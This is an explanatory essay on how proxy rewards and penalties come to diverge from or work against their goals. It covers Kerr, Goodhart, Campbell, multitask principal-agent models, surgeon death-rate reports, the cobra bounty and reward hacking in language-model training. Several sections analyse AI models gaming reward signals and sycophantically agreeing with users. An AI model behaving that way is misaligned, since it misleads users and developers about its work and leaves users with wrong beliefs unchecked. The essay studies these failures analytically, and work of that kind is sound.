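# How proxy rewards and penalties come to work against their goals, in institutions and in machine learning

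## Proxies, overseers and what counts as an inverted outcome

Governments, managers and AI developers steer behaviour with rewards and penalties, but they can seldom measure what they want. An education ministry that wants children to learn can count their test marks. A software company that wants its language model to give true and useful answers can compute a score that estimates how much people would like each answer. So they attach the reward to what they can measure. This often works well enough, but sometimes the measure improves more than what it stands for, and occasionally the outcome is worse than if nobody had offered a reward.

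Management scholars, economists and social psychologists wrote about the problem in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers now call one form of it reward hacking, in which a trained system scores well on its training or test signal in a way its designers did not intend. Four terms apply in all these settings. The overseer is whoever sets the rule, payment or training signal, such as a government, a manager or a model's developer. The agent is the person, organisation or trained system that responds to it. The goal is what the overseer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it or put it into words. The proxy is the measurable thing that the overseer rewards or penalises instead of the goal.

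### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr published the best-known statement of the problem for managers in 1975. In his update of that article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) starts from the premise that people and animals find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. He thinks hardly anyone disputes this, but he argues that many reward systems still reward behaviour the rewarders are trying to discourage and don't reward the behaviour they want.

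One of his cases is the health claims division of a large American insurance company. The firm wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained loudly, while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. A physician's statement often left it unclear which of two operations the surgeon had performed, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the firm also tracked. New clerks soon picked up the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The firm was the overseer and accurate payment was its goal, but the proxy missed most overpayments.

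Kerr's other example here comes from Broward County, Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person facing a hearing on their mental competence. For the same examination, a psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Court-appointed lawyers earned $325 if their clients lost and $175 if they won. Of the 598 proceedings begun and finished in 1993, 570 (about 95%) ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fee schedule is hard to defend, but the 95% rate is weak evidence that it influenced the verdicts, because Kerr gives no figure for hearings under a flat fee, and people seldom reach such a hearing unless somebody already doubts their competence.

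Kerr's list of causes includes a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards, which he thinks can succeed in highly predictable kinds of work but tend to displace the goal elsewhere, and a habit of rewarding whatever parts of a job are easiest to see. He also lists hypocrisy, since the rewarder is sometimes getting exactly what it wants and says otherwise. This makes it harder to show that a reward defeated its goal, because the declared goal may not be the real one. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, took the point further without alleging bad faith. They argued that modern organisations, including some that Kerr criticised, frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish against one goal may make sense given the other. The insurance company may be an example. It wanted both speed and accuracy,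 and if it valued prompt payment above the cost of some generous cheques, its clerks were serving it rather well. Anyone who claims that an incentive backfired therefore needs to specify which goal it worked against.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

In the early 1970s, central banks began adopting monetary targets. Each country picked the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation, and tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the central banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog about central banking. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend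 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He writes that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and that it rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated Goodhart's law in its best-known form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own sentence is narrower because it is about a statistical relationship. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the relationship was real, not a fluke in the data, but depended heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Deciding to use the relationship for control changes those institutions. Goodhart adds that overseers can contribute to the collapse, since authorities like to show that they have met their targets and may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

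Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this collapse with a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and then publishes it. A lender's formula, for example, might multiply a feature of each applicant by a weight w. Applicants want a high predicted score, and each can inflate the feature by an amount a, at a cost of (c/2)a². The gain from inflating is wa, so the applicant does best by choosing a = w/c, which raises the predicted score by w²/c. If w = 2 and c = 4, every applicant inflates the feature by half a unit at a cost of 0.5 and gains a full point of score, without becoming any likelier to repay. The more weight the lender puts on a feature, the more applicants gain by faking it. Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a statistician who knows the costs of manipulation can predict accurately again by calculating the expected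 inflation and subtracting it.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, reached a related claim by studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposes two "pessimistic laws" about what happens the more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making". The first is that the indicator becomes more subject to "corruption pressures", and the second is that it becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

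Campbell illustrates both effects with police work. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Campbell reports, from fieldwork that Jerome Skolnick published in 1966, that officers corrupted the number by leaving complaints unrecorded or by recording them only once they had solved the crime. The pressure also corrupted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, and each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick, who found this practice, believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed those crimes.

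Campbell supports one part of his claim, that heavier use of a measure brings heavier corruption, by comparing two sets of figures from Chicago. Officials guarded the vote count with elaborate precautions and the census with few, yet people trusted the census more. He argues that this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had used the local census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. He admits that his evidence is "predominantly anecdotal", and the Chicago comparison has only two cases.

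Goodhart's law concerns how much an overseer can still learn from an indicator, and Campbell's second law concerns damage to the activity behind the indicator. Neither implies that the goal ends up worse served than it would have been without a target. A police department that pads its clearance rate may still be catching more burglars than it did before anyone measured the rate. Later usage blurs this distinction. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to any case where people push a metric so far that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". The difference between ineffective and harmful matters a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to scrap an incentive.

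### How a score shapes a model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine how probable each possible output is for a given prompt. A trained system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions or outputs. Reinforcement learning is a way of changing the policy. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores one or more of its answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this with many prompts. The process doesn't require the model to have any information about what the score is for, or even that there is one.

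*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys where the scores come from. In the established method, people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developer then trains the model that answers prompts to get a high average r, minus a penalty that grows as its policy moves away from its starting policy.

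Other developers replace the human judges with an AI judge, which is cheaper. In mathematics and programming, they can often replace judges with automatic checkers such as unit tests. These are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct output.

Every one of these scores is a proxy, for reasons that depend on its source. An authoritative tone or neat formatting can win over people judging an answer without improving its content. The reward model learns from a limited sample of their choices and reduces many considerations to one number. An AI judge has blind spots of its own. A checker that looks only at the final result gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues write r* for what the developer wants and r̃ for the score, and call the difference the proxy gap. Training cannot use r* directly because nobody can observe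 it, and no set of rules determines whether an answer was truthful and helpful. Board games such as chess are an exception, because the rules determine who has won and a developer can score a program on the goal itself.

Wang and colleagues go on to call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of training on such compressed scores. Their argument for the proxy gap doesn't support a claim that strong. Training on an imperfect score can still leave a model better by its developer's own standards, which is why developers keep doing it. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of a hackable proxy, and Joar Skalse and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for cases where optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. Applying that definition requires a baseline to compare performance against.

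### Divergence, inversion and the baseline

For an overseer, the most important comparison is with the baseline, meaning how well the goal would have been served without the reward or penalty. Divergence means that the proxy improves more than the goal does relative to the baseline, though the goal may still improve. Inversion means that the goal ends up worse served than at the baseline. Popular writers often call inversion the "cobra effect", after a doubtful story about a colonial bounty on snakes.

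Let P(b) be the level of the proxy and G(b) the level of the goal when the overseer offers an incentive of strength b, with higher numbers better for both. Divergence occurs when P(b) is greater than P(0) and P(b) − P(0) is greater than G(b) − G(0). Inversion occurs when G(b) is less than the baseline, G(0). To test for divergence, we need to measure the proxy and the goal in comparable units or compare their percentage changes. This isn't necessary for inversion, since that test only compares the goal with its own baseline.

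An invented example shows both. A city runs an office that handles tenants' disputes with landlords, and it wants the disputes solved. It cannot easily tell from outside whether a dispute is over, so it pays the office a bonus for each case closed. The monthly figures are these:

| Bonus per case closed | Cases closed | Cases solved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | Baseline |
| Small | 30 | 20 | Divergence |
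| Large | 60 | 9 | Inversion |

The small bonus leads staff to pick up idle files, but also to close some disputes too early. Closures rise by 50% and solutions by about 11%. Solved cases fall from 90% of closures to 67%, which would alarm an inspector who looked only at that ratio. But two more tenants a month get their disputes solved, and the city can weigh that gain against the cost of the bonus. The large bonus leads staff to close a file after one telephone call. Closures triple but solutions halve, so the city would do better to offer no bonus.

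Suppose now that a medium bonus would produce 45 closures and 19 solutions. The city should not raise the bonus from small to medium, because that would make things worse. This is still not inversion, because 19 solutions is more than the 18 produced with no bonus. People who find that a target has started to do harm often conclude that they should abolish it, when they may only need to reduce the incentive attached to it.

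Every inversion in which the proxy rises is also a divergence. But if an incentive lowers both the proxy and the goal, the result is an inversion without a divergence, and the overseer gets less even of what it rewards.

The same test applies to a trained model, where the baseline is the model as it would have been without training on a given score. The developer has an advantage over the city because it can keep a copy from before that training and run both versions on the same prompts. The developer still needs a way to judge the answers that doesn't depend on the score used in training.

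### Why the baseline is hard to know

Outside a laboratory, evaluators cannot observe what would have happened without the incentive. They usually compare results with the period before it began, which can mislead in either direction. Suppose the city introduced its large bonus just as a wave of evictions made disputes much harder, and that the office would have solved only 7 cases a month without any bonus. The 9 it did solve are then an improvement, even though it solved 18 a month the year before. Or suppose the law changed in tenants' favour in the year of the small bonus, and the office would have solved 25 cases a month without any bonus. The rise from 18 to 20 then hides an inversion. Campbell opened his paper with this difficulty, the "flux of historical changes that would have been going anyway", and thought evaluators were often unable to tell whether a project had any effect at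 all.

Chance is another source of error. Programmes often target the worst performers, some of whom were just unlucky when they were measured and tend to do better next time with or without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Campbell mentions rumours that remedial teaching schemes exploited it by admitting only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test, so that a second test would show gains. Similarly, if a city introduces a bonus after its office's worst month, the office will probably solve more cases even if the bonus has no effect, and people will credit the bonus.

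What the agent would have done without the incentive is just as uncertain. If the office's staff are contractors who would not have turned up without the bonus, the baseline is zero cases solved, and 60 closures with 9 solutions is a poor return on the bonus rather than an inversion. Other employees would have worked hard anyway. Kerr allows that some soldiers are patriotic and some workers care about doing a job well without any formal reward; in such cases, he writes, the rewarder is "only a fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that accounting research after Kerr came to treat measurement and pay as sufficient to produce the behaviour an employer wants, and stopped examining the other levers that firms use. Those levers account for much of the baseline, so an overseer who forgets about them will set it too low and credit the bonus with work that people were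 already doing.

Campbell's remedy was to assign programmes by lottery. The city could pay the bonus to half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare solved cases across the two groups. He acknowledged that administrators resist randomising and that participants drop out unevenly. People who know they have lost the lottery may also lose heart or work harder to compensate, so their offices don't show exactly what would have happened if no office had received a bonus. He still judged the remaining bias considerably smaller than the bias from more casual ways of choosing a comparison group.

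Few of the classic cases meet that standard. Campbell describes an employment office, much like the invented one, where managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled. Staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews and placements. This is good evidence of divergence, but Campbell doesn't report how many people found suitable work before the rating began, so we can't tell whether there was inversion.

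### Neighbouring failures

An incentive can also fail without harming its goal. Kerr's insurance company offered a 5% raise to outstanding employees, at most two in each section, and 4% to nearly everybody else who kept out of trouble. Many employees were indifferent to the extra one percent, so it did little to encourage hard work. The city's bonus would fail in the same way if the office kept closing 20 cases and solving 18. The city would waste its money, but the tenants would be no worse off.

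In other cases the goal is well served at someone else's expense. Once Hennessy and Goodhart's lender has learned to correct for inflated applications, it predicts repayment as accurately as if everyone had been honest. Applicants still inflate, because one who stopped would look worse than the rest, and they bear the cost for no gain. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an externality, a cost that the decision-maker does not bear, and show that a planner who counted the applicants' costs would choose a formula that gave them less reason to manipulate.

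How broadly the goal is defined determines which side of this line a case falls on. If the goal covers only the lender's accounts, the applicants' wasted effort is a harm to outsiders. A regulator whose goal includes borrowers' welfare would have to subtract that waste from the benefit of better lending, and if the waste were larger, the outcome would be inverted. In Broward County, the hearing exists to reach the right verdict about the person being assessed, so the injury to someone wrongly declared incompetent counts against the county's own goal, even though that person may seem like a bystander to a dispute about psychiatrists' fees.

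## Effort moved away from what is not measured

An agent can damage the overseer's goal without faking anything. Hennessy and Goodhart's loan applicants inflated their data, but a teacher who drills pupils for a test is doing real work that the school wants. The teacher's time and attention are limited, though, so drilling leaves less of both for other things the school wants that the test doesn't measure.

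*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of this problem. It uses the example of a then-current dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on standardised tests. In earlier models the agent had a single task, and the only drawback of stronger incentives was risk. Test scores, for example, depend partly on luck, and a cautious teacher would want to be compensated for that risk. When the agent has several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

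### Two tasks and one bonus

The agent in the model chooses how much effort to put into each task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, so a teacher on a flat wage still teaches both basic skills and reasoning. They also allow the tasks to compete, so that more effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome. The agent adds effort to a task until the pay for a little more only just makes up for the added burden.

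Some invented numbers show what follows. On a flat wage, a teacher spends 10 hours a week preparing lessons in basic skills and 10 hours preparing lessons in reasoning. Let x and y be the extra hours on each, negative if the teacher cuts back, and let the personal cost in dollars be ½x² + ½y² + ½xy. The school uses test results to pay a bonus of b dollars for each hour of effort on basic skills, and it pays nothing extra for reasoning. The teacher therefore chooses x and y so that

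x + ½y = b and y + ½x = 0.

The second equation gives y = −½x, so the teacher gives up half an hour of reasoning for every extra hour of basic skills. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 4b/3 and y = −2b/3. Finally, suppose the two kinds of teaching depend on each other, so that the value of the pupils' education is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other.

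| Bonus per hour | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value of education | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 | Baseline |
| $3 | 14 | 8 | 112 | Divergence |
| $6 | 18 | 6 | 108 | Divergence |
| $9 | 22 | 4 | 88 | Inversion |

The teacher works longer hours at every bonus, and test results keep improving as the bonus rises. The value of education peaks at a bonus of $3.75 and falls below the baseline once the bonus passes $7.50. An overseer who sees only the test results and the hours cannot tell when the bonus has passed either amount.

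This result depends on the tasks competing. If practice in basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, the ½xy term would have a minus sign, and a $3 bonus would raise reasoning to 12 hours and the value to 168. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when the tasks complement each other. The dispute over teachers' pay is partly about whether these tasks compete or complement each other in classrooms, which the model can't settle.

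### When a flat wage is better

Even a small bonus does harm if the neglected task is valuable enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus, counting the overseer's benefit minus the agent's costs of effort and risk. In simplified notation it is

b = (V₁ − sV₂) / (1 + R).

Here V₁ and V₂ are what another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the overseer, and s is the number of unmeasured hours the agent gives up for each extra measured hour. R grows with the noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk. In the teacher's case s is ½. If an hour of basic skills is always worth $1 and an hour of reasoning $3, the top of the formula is 1 − 1.5, which is negative. The flat wage yields $40 of education and a $3 bonus yields $38. The formula gives a negative bonus, which would penalise good test results, but a teacher could respond by deliberately letting pupils do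 badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when agents can freely lower their measured performance, the best choice may be no incentive at all, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a more extreme result for a builder remodelling a home. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder cares only about total effort, not how it is split between punctuality and care, that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner. On a flat wage, the builder is willing to split the effort as the owner wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all of the effort into finishing on time, so the flat wage is best even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. A small bonus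 could do some good in the teacher's case because the teacher found it harder and harder to depart from the usual hours on either task.

The overseer can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another worker the remaining tasks and weak incentives. A school could pay one teacher according to students' results in basic skills and pay another a flat wage to teach reasoning, provided the two kinds of teaching can be separated.

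The evidence offered for the model is the contracts firms choose. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a franchisee who runs down the business loses its future value, but a salaried manager doesn't, so a strong bonus for this year's sales would be more likely to lead the manager to run the business down. The pattern fits the model, but it only shows which contracts firms chose. Testing whether incentives worked against their goals requires data on the outcomes.

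### Published death rates for heart surgeons

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries, in December 1990. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states hoped to help patients find better surgeons and to give surgeons more reason to improve. But the rates covered only patients who had the operation, so surgeons could keep their rates low by declining to operate on the sickest patients.

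If a surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 die, and 50 sicker patients, of whom 5 die, the surgeon's death rate is 4.7%. Turning the sicker patients away would lower the rate to 2%. But if 10 of those 50 then died without surgery, deaths among all 150 patients would rise from 7 to 12.

Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which should have reduced the temptation to avoid sicker patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give reasons why it might persist. Analysts can adjust only for what is in their data, and a doctor usually knows more about the patient. Results for very sick patients also vary more, so surgeons might avoid them for fear that a few unlucky deaths would ruin their reputations. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier candidates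 because of the scores.

Earlier studies had found large drops in deaths after bypass surgery in New York. Dranove and colleagues suspected that the mix of patients having surgery had changed. They therefore also followed elderly people admitted with heart attacks, many of whom were candidates for surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who has a heart attack. Their data covered about 1.8 million such admissions across the United States between 1987 and 1994.

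Dranove and colleagues compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. They used patients' hospital spending in the year before admission as a sign of how ill they already were. Between 1990 and 1994, average prior spending among bypass patients fell by 7.0% in the two states and rose by 0.1% in all the others. After adjusting for other differences between hospitals, they estimated that the scores had lowered bypass patients' average prior spending by 4% to 5%. They found no such fall among heart attack patients, which suggests that surgeons were selecting healthier patients for bypass surgery, rather than that the population had become healthier.

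The proxy improved, with deaths within a year of bypass surgery falling by about one percentage point relative to other states. But the share of heart attack patients readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about half a point. The harm was concentrated among those who had been in hospital during the previous year. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points more than that of healthier patients, against a usual rate of 9.4%. The estimated rise in their death rate was 0.8 points assuming the scores took effect in both states in 1993, but it was not statistically significant assuming New York's took effect in 1991. Healthier patients had more bypass operations, and their heart failure outcomes improved slightly.

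Dranove and colleagues used other states to estimate what would have happened without the scores, and concluded that the scores reduced patients' welfare in the short run. The main risk to that conclusion is that something else may have changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. The researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they compared the two states only with their neighbours, and when they allowed the two states a separate trend, though some other results weakened. The study covers at most the first four years of the scores. The researchers found signs that sicker patients were moving to teaching hospitals, and better matching of patients to hospitals might bring larger benefits later.

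### The penalty for hospital readmissions

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, penalises hospitals when too many patients are readmitted soon after discharge. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home. It could also reduce them by turning away people who need a bed, and deaths might then rise. Researchers have disagreed about whether that happened.

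For heart attacks, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) gives little sign of it. The study used the trend before the programme to project death rates in the 30 days after discharge, then compared these projections with the actual rates once penalties were in force. The death rate among Black patients, which started at 7.04%, was 1.52 percentage points lower than projected. The rate among white patients, which started at 7.47%, was 0.13 points higher than projected, a difference that chance could easily explain.

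The projection assumes that the old trend would have continued. The estimate for Black patients is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no change to a fall of 3 points. But readmissions followed similar trends in the two groups while deaths did not, so changes in readmissions are unlikely to explain the difference in deaths. The programme also covered patients with heart failure or pneumonia, and these findings do not rule out harm to them.

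### An optimiser that leaves out some values

The teacher in the earlier example spent some lessons on reasoning at every bonus in the table, partly because the teacher was willing to teach it anyway. A computer program that maximises a score may have nothing similar to keep it working on what the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an optimiser indefinitely pursues a proxy that leaves out some of what its overseer values.

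In their model, the world has a number of features, and the overseer wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the features can't all increase forever, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The optimiser receives a proxy that depends on only some of the features. If it settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score.

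Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, so that overall value is 16. The optimiser might first reach 5 for all four, raising overall value to 20. If it keeps increasing the proxy until diversity and well-being fall to their minimum of zero, revenue and engagement each reach about 7.1 and overall value falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

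Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to guarantee that the overseer can end up worse off by any chosen amount, whichever features the proxy includes. First, for any level of value, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must have a low enough minimum value.

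The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. One reason is that optimising a proxy can increase total value even when compactness holds. In Neth's example, two features, x and y, are valuable and the goal is to maximise their total, but the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Maximising x leads to y = 0 and a total of about 4.25, which is a loss from a starting point of x = y = 3 but a small gain from x = y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, y reaches zero before its loss exceeds the gain in x.

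Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth points out that proxies can do harm on such views too. He offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance** holds when every best affordable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance** holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today, and any affordable state with that feature at its floor would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the overseer worse off than at the start.

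In Neth's example the best total is about 6.64, and maximising x falls about 2.4 short of it from either starting point. Compared with the starting point, the total falls by 1.75 in the first case and rises by 0.25 in the second. The starting point can serve as the baseline because only the optimiser changes anything in the model. Neth acknowledges that this is often untrue outside the model.

Actual Balance seems plausible for many things people care about, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. It states that losing an omitted feature would outweigh any achievable gain from the proxy, and an overseer has to establish that case by case. The result also describes where optimisation ends but not how quickly it gets there, and developers can restrain it on the way. For instance, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that capping the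 reward limits how far a model can move from its starting policy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. If the optimiser could hold every omitted feature constant, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. Alternatively, the overseer could keep changing the proxy to cover whichever features currently matter most and least. Neth objects that both remedies require overseers to keep track of features they left out because they couldn't measure them. He more modestly proposes stopping when things start getting worse. Overseers would then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, though he admits that even this can be hard to judge.

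### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI training. Their main theorem rests on four axioms that they regard as hard to deny: the quality of a model's output has at least two dimensions, the evaluation does not cover all of them, the model's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and the model has a finite budget of effort, such as computation.

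For the theorem, Wang and Huang also assume that the model behaves as though it maximised a mixture of the evaluation's priorities and the developer's true ones. A dimension that the evaluation covers gets weight from both, while one that it misses gets weight only from the developer's priorities. With diminishing returns to effort on every dimension, the model puts too little effort into what the evaluation misses and produces less total value than it could with the same budget.

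Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the highest possible total, 14.1. If the evaluation covers only the first quality and the mixture gives the second quality half the weight of the first, the model splits its effort 80 to 20 and the total is 13.4.

Wang and Huang compare the trained model with a perfect use of its budget, not with the untrained model, so that loss does not yet establish inversion. The imperfect reward raised the total if the untrained model would have split its effort 95 to 5, for a total of 12.0, but lowered it if the split would have been 70 to 30, for a total of 13.8. The axioms don't determine how the untrained model would have split its effort. Removing the evaluation's weights from Wang and Huang's formula does return the ideal split,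 but only because the formula then describes a model that already works at full capacity on exactly what its developer wants, and so would not need the training.

The strict loss can also disappear when the ideal plan gives no effort to a quality outside the evaluation, because a model that also gives it none does no worse than the ideal.

A fifth axiom extends the argument to models that use tools such as search engines or code interpreters. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, because the output of one may be the wrong input for another. If every pair matters, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who can check three qualities per tool could cover all 15 with 5 tools, but only 60 of the 210 with 20 tools. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast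 as the square of the number of tools.

They infer that reward hacking will get worse without bound, but this doesn't follow from the falling share alone. Many of the unchecked combinations may matter very little, and one check may catch several faults. Their prediction can still be tested by giving the same base model more tools and measuring whether its quality gets worse on the dimensions outside the evaluation.

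### Approval in place of accuracy

Developers who train language models on human preferences reward approval, partly in the hope of making the models accurate. Approval and accuracy usually go together because people tend to prefer correct answers, but people also like to hear that they are right. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth.

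Wang and Huang illustrate their theory with sycophancy, supposing that the people comparing answers struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, so the reward model overvalues pleasing the user. Suppose the true weights are 3 for accuracy and 1 for pleasing the user, the reward's weights are 1 and 2, and the model's behaviour reflects an equal mixture of the two sets. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2 and pleasing a weight of 1.5. With the same square-root returns as before, the ideal split of 100 units is 90 for accuracy and 10 for pleasing, but the model's split is 64 to 36. Accuracy suffers even though the evaluation covers it, because the reward gives it too little weight.

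Scarce effort only partly explains flattery. When a user has made a mistake, no answer can both agree with the user and be right, however much computation the model uses.

Whether rewarding approval causes inversion depends on how accurate the model was before. Suppose 100 users each state a belief and ask whether it is true, and 70 of them are right. A model that always agrees will be accurate 70 times. If it was accurate 80 times before the training, the reward for approval has inverted the outcome. If it was accurate only 60 times, accuracy has improved. But the model now tells all 30 users who were wrong that they are right, and those users most needed a correction. As with the surgeons' scores, the average can improve while the people with the most at stake do worse.

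Wang and Huang did not test their example on a model. They rely on earlier work by Perez and colleagues for evidence that sycophancy occurs. Neth also attributes sycophancy to training on what users like. A developer could test for inversion by asking earlier and later versions of the model questions with known answers, while varying the user's stated opinion.

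## Payments that reward making more of the problem

The surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania could improve their figures by turning sick patients away, but they had nothing to gain from making people ill. Other incentives can reward people for creating the problem. An overseer who wants less of something harmful, such as vermin or a polluting gas, often pays people for each unit they remove. If nobody charges for creating units, an agent can repeatedly create and remove them to collect the payment.

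### When the cycle pays

Let p be the payment for each unit removed, m the agent's cost of making a unit and r the cost of removing it. The cycle is profitable when

p > m + r.

If making the unit also yields a product that sells for v, the condition becomes p + v > m + r. A large enough payment can then make it profitable to run a factory whose product sells at a loss.

The overseer can't always avoid the problem by paying less, because the payment still has to exceed the cost of finding and removing the units that already exist. Suppose a district offers a $3 bounty on wild rabbits. Catching one costs a hunter $2 in time, and raising one in a hutch and killing it costs $4, so the bounty attracts hunters but not breeders. As rabbits become scarce, the cost of catching one rises to $5, and the district raises the bounty to $6 to keep the hunters working. A hunter now makes $1 on each rabbit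 and a breeder makes $2, so the bounty rewards breeding more than hunting when few wild rabbits are left.

If the breeders kill every rabbit they raise, breeding wastes the district's money but doesn't affect the wild population. The bounty increases the wild population only if more rabbits get from the hutches into the fields than it has led hunters to remove. In the best-known story about a bounty, this happens because breeders release their animals all at once.

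### The cobra bounty

The story goes that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving more cobras than before.

The evidence for this is poor, according to the Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society rescues and conserves snakes in India and wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it isn't neutral. But it quotes dated newspapers and government documents that others can check.

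In 1872 the government of the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake killed. It paid for 74 snakes that March and for 425,057 in March 1873. Over the full year it paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the bounty to cobras and halved it to one anna. That September the *Morning Advertiser* mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the reward. The newspaper doubted it, because the province had so much uncultivated land that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. The rising count doesn't show whether people bred snakes, since more hunting would also have raised it.

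The idea soon reached officials elsewhere. In an 1877 resolution, the government of Bombay rejected higher rewards for snakes, arguing that they would "put a premium on breeding them". The resolution cited no case of anyone breeding snakes for the reward.

Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. Its honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought this "highly improbable", and as far as he knew cobras had never bred in confinement. He suspected the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs in the wild and hatched them to claim the reward for any venomous young. Phipson approved of this, though it probably inflated the count a little, because many of the hatchlings would have died young anyway.

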